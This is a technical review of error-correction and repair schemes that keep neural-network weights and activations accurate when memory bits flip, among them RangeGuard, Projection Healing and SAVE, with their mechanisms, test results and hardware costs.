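SECDED can detect two flipped bits but can't locate them, so the program normally stops. Ordinary software has to stop because any wrong value could ruin its result. A neural network can usually tolerate a small error in one weight, so a protection method only has to prevent large errors.

### Setting damaged weights to zero

Raji, Zaree and Soroush (2025), in *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, give each 16-bit weight its own SECDED code. The hardware corrects a single wrong bit. If two bits are wrong, it sets the whole weight to zero and continues running, so the error in the weight is never larger than its original magnitude.

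One test allowed at most two flips per weight, which is close to the two-bit weight fault, but it placed the flips at random, so the results combine weights with no, one and two wrong bits. The network was LeNet, a digit recognizer with about 80,000 weights. With one bit in ten flipped, its accuracy was over 300% higher than with SECDED alone, which left it doing little better than guessing. The method increases circuit area by 47.5%. Much of this overhead comes from giving each weight a separate code, because 16 data bits need six check bits, while 64 need only eight.

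An older method, weight nulling, avoids the extra storage by using the lowest bit of each weight as a parity bit. It sets the weight to zero if the parity check fails. Parity cannot detect two flips in the same weight. When Ko and colleagues simulated two random flips in a 256-bit block, weight nulling missed the 5.9% of cases in which both landed in the same 16-bit weight.

### Using spare bits inside the weights

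Ahmadilivani and colleagues protect only the top exponent bit of each weight. They overwrite the two lowest mantissa bits with copies of it, then take a majority vote of the three bits before the network runs. In tests on two small image-recognition models, SECDED kept accuracy high up to a bit error rate of one in 100,000. The voting method did so up to three times that rate, and the two methods together up to ten times. The faulty weights in these tests had varying numbers of wrong bits.

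Two flips in one weight can still make the vote return the wrong value if they hit two of the three copies of the top exponent bit. In FP16, three of the 120 possible pairs (2.5%) do this, compared with the 12.5% that corrupt the bit when it is unprotected. Adjacent flips are a bigger problem because the two spare copies sit next to each other and, if both flip, outvote a correct exponent bit. One adjacent pair in 15 therefore still causes a large error, compared with two in 15 without the vote.

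Lee and Yang, in *Value-aware Parity Insertion ECC for Fault-tolerant Deep Neural Network*, aim to repair two flips exactly. They store 8-bit weights as a sign and a magnitude. Small weights rarely use the highest magnitude bits, so these can hold check bits instead. For larger weights, the method uses the two lowest bits, as Fuengfusin and Tamukoh explain. A 64-bit block then contains 14 check bits, enough to correct any two flips, with no retraining. In tests by Ko and colleagues, the method repaired every pair of flips, adjacent or not, but only 0.2% of faults that could affect up to 16 neighbouring bits.

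In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) use a stronger code to protect the top few bits of each weight in the most sensitive layers of quantized networks. They store the check bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive layers. In their language-model tests, each codeword had 48 data bits and 88 check bits, and the code could correct 12 errors, so two flips are well within its limits. Across ten image models and ten language models, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of normal even when 12% of bits were wrong.

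That result depends on Rahaman and colleagues' assumption that errors hit only the protected layers and leave the hidden check bits intact. At a 12% error rate, about six of the 48 data bits are then wrong, which the code can correct. If the check bits were equally exposed, about 16 of all 136 bits would be wrong, and most codewords would fail.

### RangeGuard

RangeGuard, proposed by Ko and colleagues, uses the 16 check bits that GPU memory already provides for each 32-byte block. It divides the number line into a few ranges and gives each value a short label for its range. The check bits protect these labels instead of the values.

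1. When the hardware writes a block, it looks up the label of each value and calculates check bits from the labels. It stores the data and the check bits, but not the labels.
2. When it reads the block, it works out the labels again from the data, which may contain errors.
3. A Reed–Solomon decoder compares these labels with the stored check bits and corrects any wrong labels.
4. The hardware replaces each value whose label was wrong with a representative value from the correct range.

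Short labels make the small number of check bits go much further. A block holds eight 32-bit values. At two check symbols for each wrong symbol, restoring any two of them exactly would take four 32-bit check symbols, or 128 bits. With 16 ranges, a label has only four bits, so four check symbols take up

4 × 4 = 16 bits

The code can correct two wrong labels even if all 64 data bits of the two values are wrong. Errors that leave a value in its range don't change its label, so any number of them can occur without using up the code's capacity.

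With 16-bit weights, two neighbouring weights share a symbol. Ko and colleagues designed two versions. The 4-bit version has four ranges per weight and can correct two symbols in a block. The 8-bit version has 16 ranges, so its replacement values are closer to the originals, but it can correct only one symbol.

The example four-range map for BF16 uses only the exponent. Its ranges are magnitudes below 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, and 8 or more, with representative values of 0.5, 2, 4 and 8. The table shows what happens to a weight of 0.02 when two of its bits flip.

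| Bits flipped | Weight read from memory | Range | Weight the network uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 (mantissa) | 0.024 | below 2 | 0.024 |
| 9 and 8 (exponent) | 1.28 | below 2 | 1.28 |
| 14 and 13 (exponent) | 3.7 × 10^17 | 8 or more | 0.5 |

The two mantissa flips barely change the weight, and RangeGuard ignores them. In the last row, the weight moves to the highest range. If the four ranges are labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the neighbouring weight is also below 2, the symbol the two weights share changes from 0000 to 1100. The decoder restores 0000, and the hardware replaces the huge weight with 0.5. With an input of 0.1, the layer's output shifts by about 0.05 instead of 3.7 × 10^16.

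The replacement is still 25 times the original weight, and zero would have been closer. Ko and colleagues chose this map for values with a standard deviation of 4, far more than is typical of weights, so that it would also suit activations. The wide ranges also let the weight in the middle row grow 64-fold without leaving its range, so RangeGuard doesn't correct it. With this map, RangeGuard also misses a flipped sign bit.

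Both versions handle any two flips in one weight, since these affect only one symbol. Two flips in different weights are harder to handle. When Ko and colleagues placed two flips at random in a block, the 4-bit version limited the error every time. The 8-bit version limited it in 94.5% of cases and reported the rest as uncorrectable. HBM3-style protection detects most such pairs without correcting them, so RangeGuard could prevent many interruptions.

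The accuracy tests used a mix of faults based on a study of DDR5 memory, with 100 runs for each setting. Adjacent double flips made up about 13% of the faults, and 32-bit faults from failing drivers made up more than half. The table shows the bit error rates at which accuracy fell sharply without protection and the highest rates at which RangeGuard kept accuracy near normal.

| Model | Sharp fall without protection | Near normal with RangeGuard |
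|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | about 10^(−8) | up to 10^(−7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 10^(−10) | up to 10^(−7) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 10^(−10) | up to 10^(−6) |

These results are stronger evidence about activations than about weights. Ko and colleagues injected faults into both, but a run of Llama-3.2-1B involves about 156 billion activations and only one billion weights, so more than 99% of the flips hit activations.

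RangeGuard assumes that a fault damages bits within one aligned 32-bit region and that a block has at most one or two damaged regions, depending on the version. It can almost never repair a fault that corrupts the whole block, but it detects 99.998% of these faults.

The circuits for the 8-bit version of RangeGuard need about 88,000 transistors, a negligible share of a modern GPU's total. Each read takes one extra clock cycle, which slowed 11 programs on a simulated V100 by 0.008% on average. SECDED restores a single flipped bit exactly, while RangeGuard either leaves the error in place or substitutes an approximate value. The design therefore lets the operating system choose conventional ECC for data that must be exact. RangeGuard also requires a new memory controller, so software alone can't add it to existing GPUs.

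### Projection Healing

Projection Healing, a method Ma and Bloom designed for satellites, needs no check bits because training makes the weights partly predictable from one another. Each row of a weight matrix feeds one output of a layer, and any row of N numbers can be written as a sum of N cosine waves. During training, a penalty pushes the network to keep about 95% of each row's content in 32 fixed waves. A second penalty does the same for the layer's outputs.

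If a bit flip changes one weight, that weight no longer fits the pattern. The program approximates the row t with the 32 waves, which gives a reconstruction r, and scores each weight by how far it lies from the reconstruction:

s_i = (t_i − r_i)² / max(|t|)²

The program flags a row if its highest score exceeds 0.18 and is more than twice the row's average. Within a flagged row, it treats weights that score above about 0.35 as damaged. The first reconstruction still contains part of the error, so the program makes a second one without the damaged weights and takes their new values from it. It then checks the layer's outputs in much the same way to catch errors it missed in the weights.

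The thresholds limit which flips the method can repair. In a row of 200 weights, the 32 waves reproduce on average 32/200, or 16%, of an isolated error at its own position, leaving a residual of 84%. The weights are 8-bit integers, and the largest in each row is 127 steps. A flipped sign bit changes a weight by 128 steps and scores about 0.7. A flip in the next bit changes it by 64 steps and scores about (0.84 × 64/127)² ≈ 0.18, which is too low for a repair. This agrees with Ma and Bloom's measurements, in which sign-bit flips raised the share of flagged rows by 77 percentage points and flips in the next bit raised it by only 4.

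A second flip can therefore cause the program to miss the first. If the top two bits of a small weight both flip, the changes partly cancel and leave an error of 64 steps. The program would usually repair the weight if only the sign bit flipped but miss the double flip, even though it does less damage.

Ma and Bloom tested six networks, with 18,000 to 70,000 parameters, that predict quantities such as house prices, the distances of galaxies and the remaining life of jet engines. The simulated bursts varied in length, so the results do not isolate two-bit faults. Ma and Bloom measured how much damage could build up before the prediction error rose by a set amount, and they call the time this takes the scrub interval. The table shows the median increase in this interval compared with unprotected memory.

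| Allowed rise in error | SECDED | Projection Healing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.62 times | 2.04 times |
| 10% | 1.43 times | 2.06 times |
| 50% | 1.07 times | 1.96 times |

The advantage over SECDED depends on the share of strikes that flip several bits, which Ma and Bloom assume is 33%. When the share was 10%, SECDED allowed the longer interval at the 5% limit. Their simulated strikes defeat interleaving more often than real clusters of cells would, but never damage SECDED's check bits.

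Some of the benefit comes from training rather than repair. Turning on the repair in an already trained network reduced the excess error by 23% on average. The full method's excess error was only 14% lower than that of a network trained to tolerate faults but without the wave patterns.

The repair also takes a lot of computation. For a layer with N inputs and outputs and k waves, the amount of arithmetic relative to an unprotected layer is

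1 + 4k/N + 4k/(Q · b)

where b is the number of inputs processed together and Q the number of inferences between weight repairs. With N = 128, k = 32 and one input at a time, repairing the weights before every inference takes about 130 times the usual arithmetic. Repairing them every 256 inferences and writing the results back reduces this to 2.5 times, but Ma and Bloom did not test repeated write-backs under radiation. They also assume that the scale factors stay intact.

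Even without faults, the method raised the prediction error by a median of 0.3%, and by 11.8% for a network that predicts when boiling stops cooling a heated tube effectively. Ma and Bloom estimate that in low Earth orbit, this network's error would take 6.0 years to rise by 5% with the method and 1.7 years without protection. By the same calculation, it would take 5.2 years with SECDED, and the network would be more accurate to begin with. They consider the method unnecessary at aircraft altitudes and on the ground because too few bits flip there. Adding the method to an existing model also requires retraining.

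### Comparing weights with a clean copy

*SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining by keeping an intact copy of the model in main memory. After the GPU finishes a layer, it sends that layer's weights back to the CPU, which compares them with the originals while the GPU works on the next layer. If they differ, the system repeats the computation from the faulty layer. The comparison detects two flips in a weight as easily as one, and misses flips only if the bits flip back before the check.

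Activations have no clean copy, so SAVE puts the most sensitive ones in a small area of reliable GPU memory and checks the others by testing whether they are in a possible range or by partly recomputing them. The method assumes that bits never flip in about 6 MB of GPU memory, the GPU's caches and registers, or the computer's main memory. Zheng and colleagues base the 6 MB on a protected area in NVIDIA's Orin, a processor for cars and robots.

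Tests of SAVE used image-recognition and decision-making models with anything from a few flips to 4,096, either at consecutive addresses or in a pattern based on satellite memory. Without protection, three consecutive flips could reduce accuracy to below 5%. With SAVE, accuracy stayed within 1% of normal. There is no separate result for exactly two flips in one weight.

Inference with SAVE took up to 9% longer, except in an image model with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, where it took 10% to 15% longer. SAVE also used 20% more processor time and kept a full copy of the model in main memory. Zheng and colleagues leave large language models to future work. Checking a model with 140 GB of weights after every token would be slow, because even a fast 64 GB-per-second connection would take more than two seconds to send the weights back.
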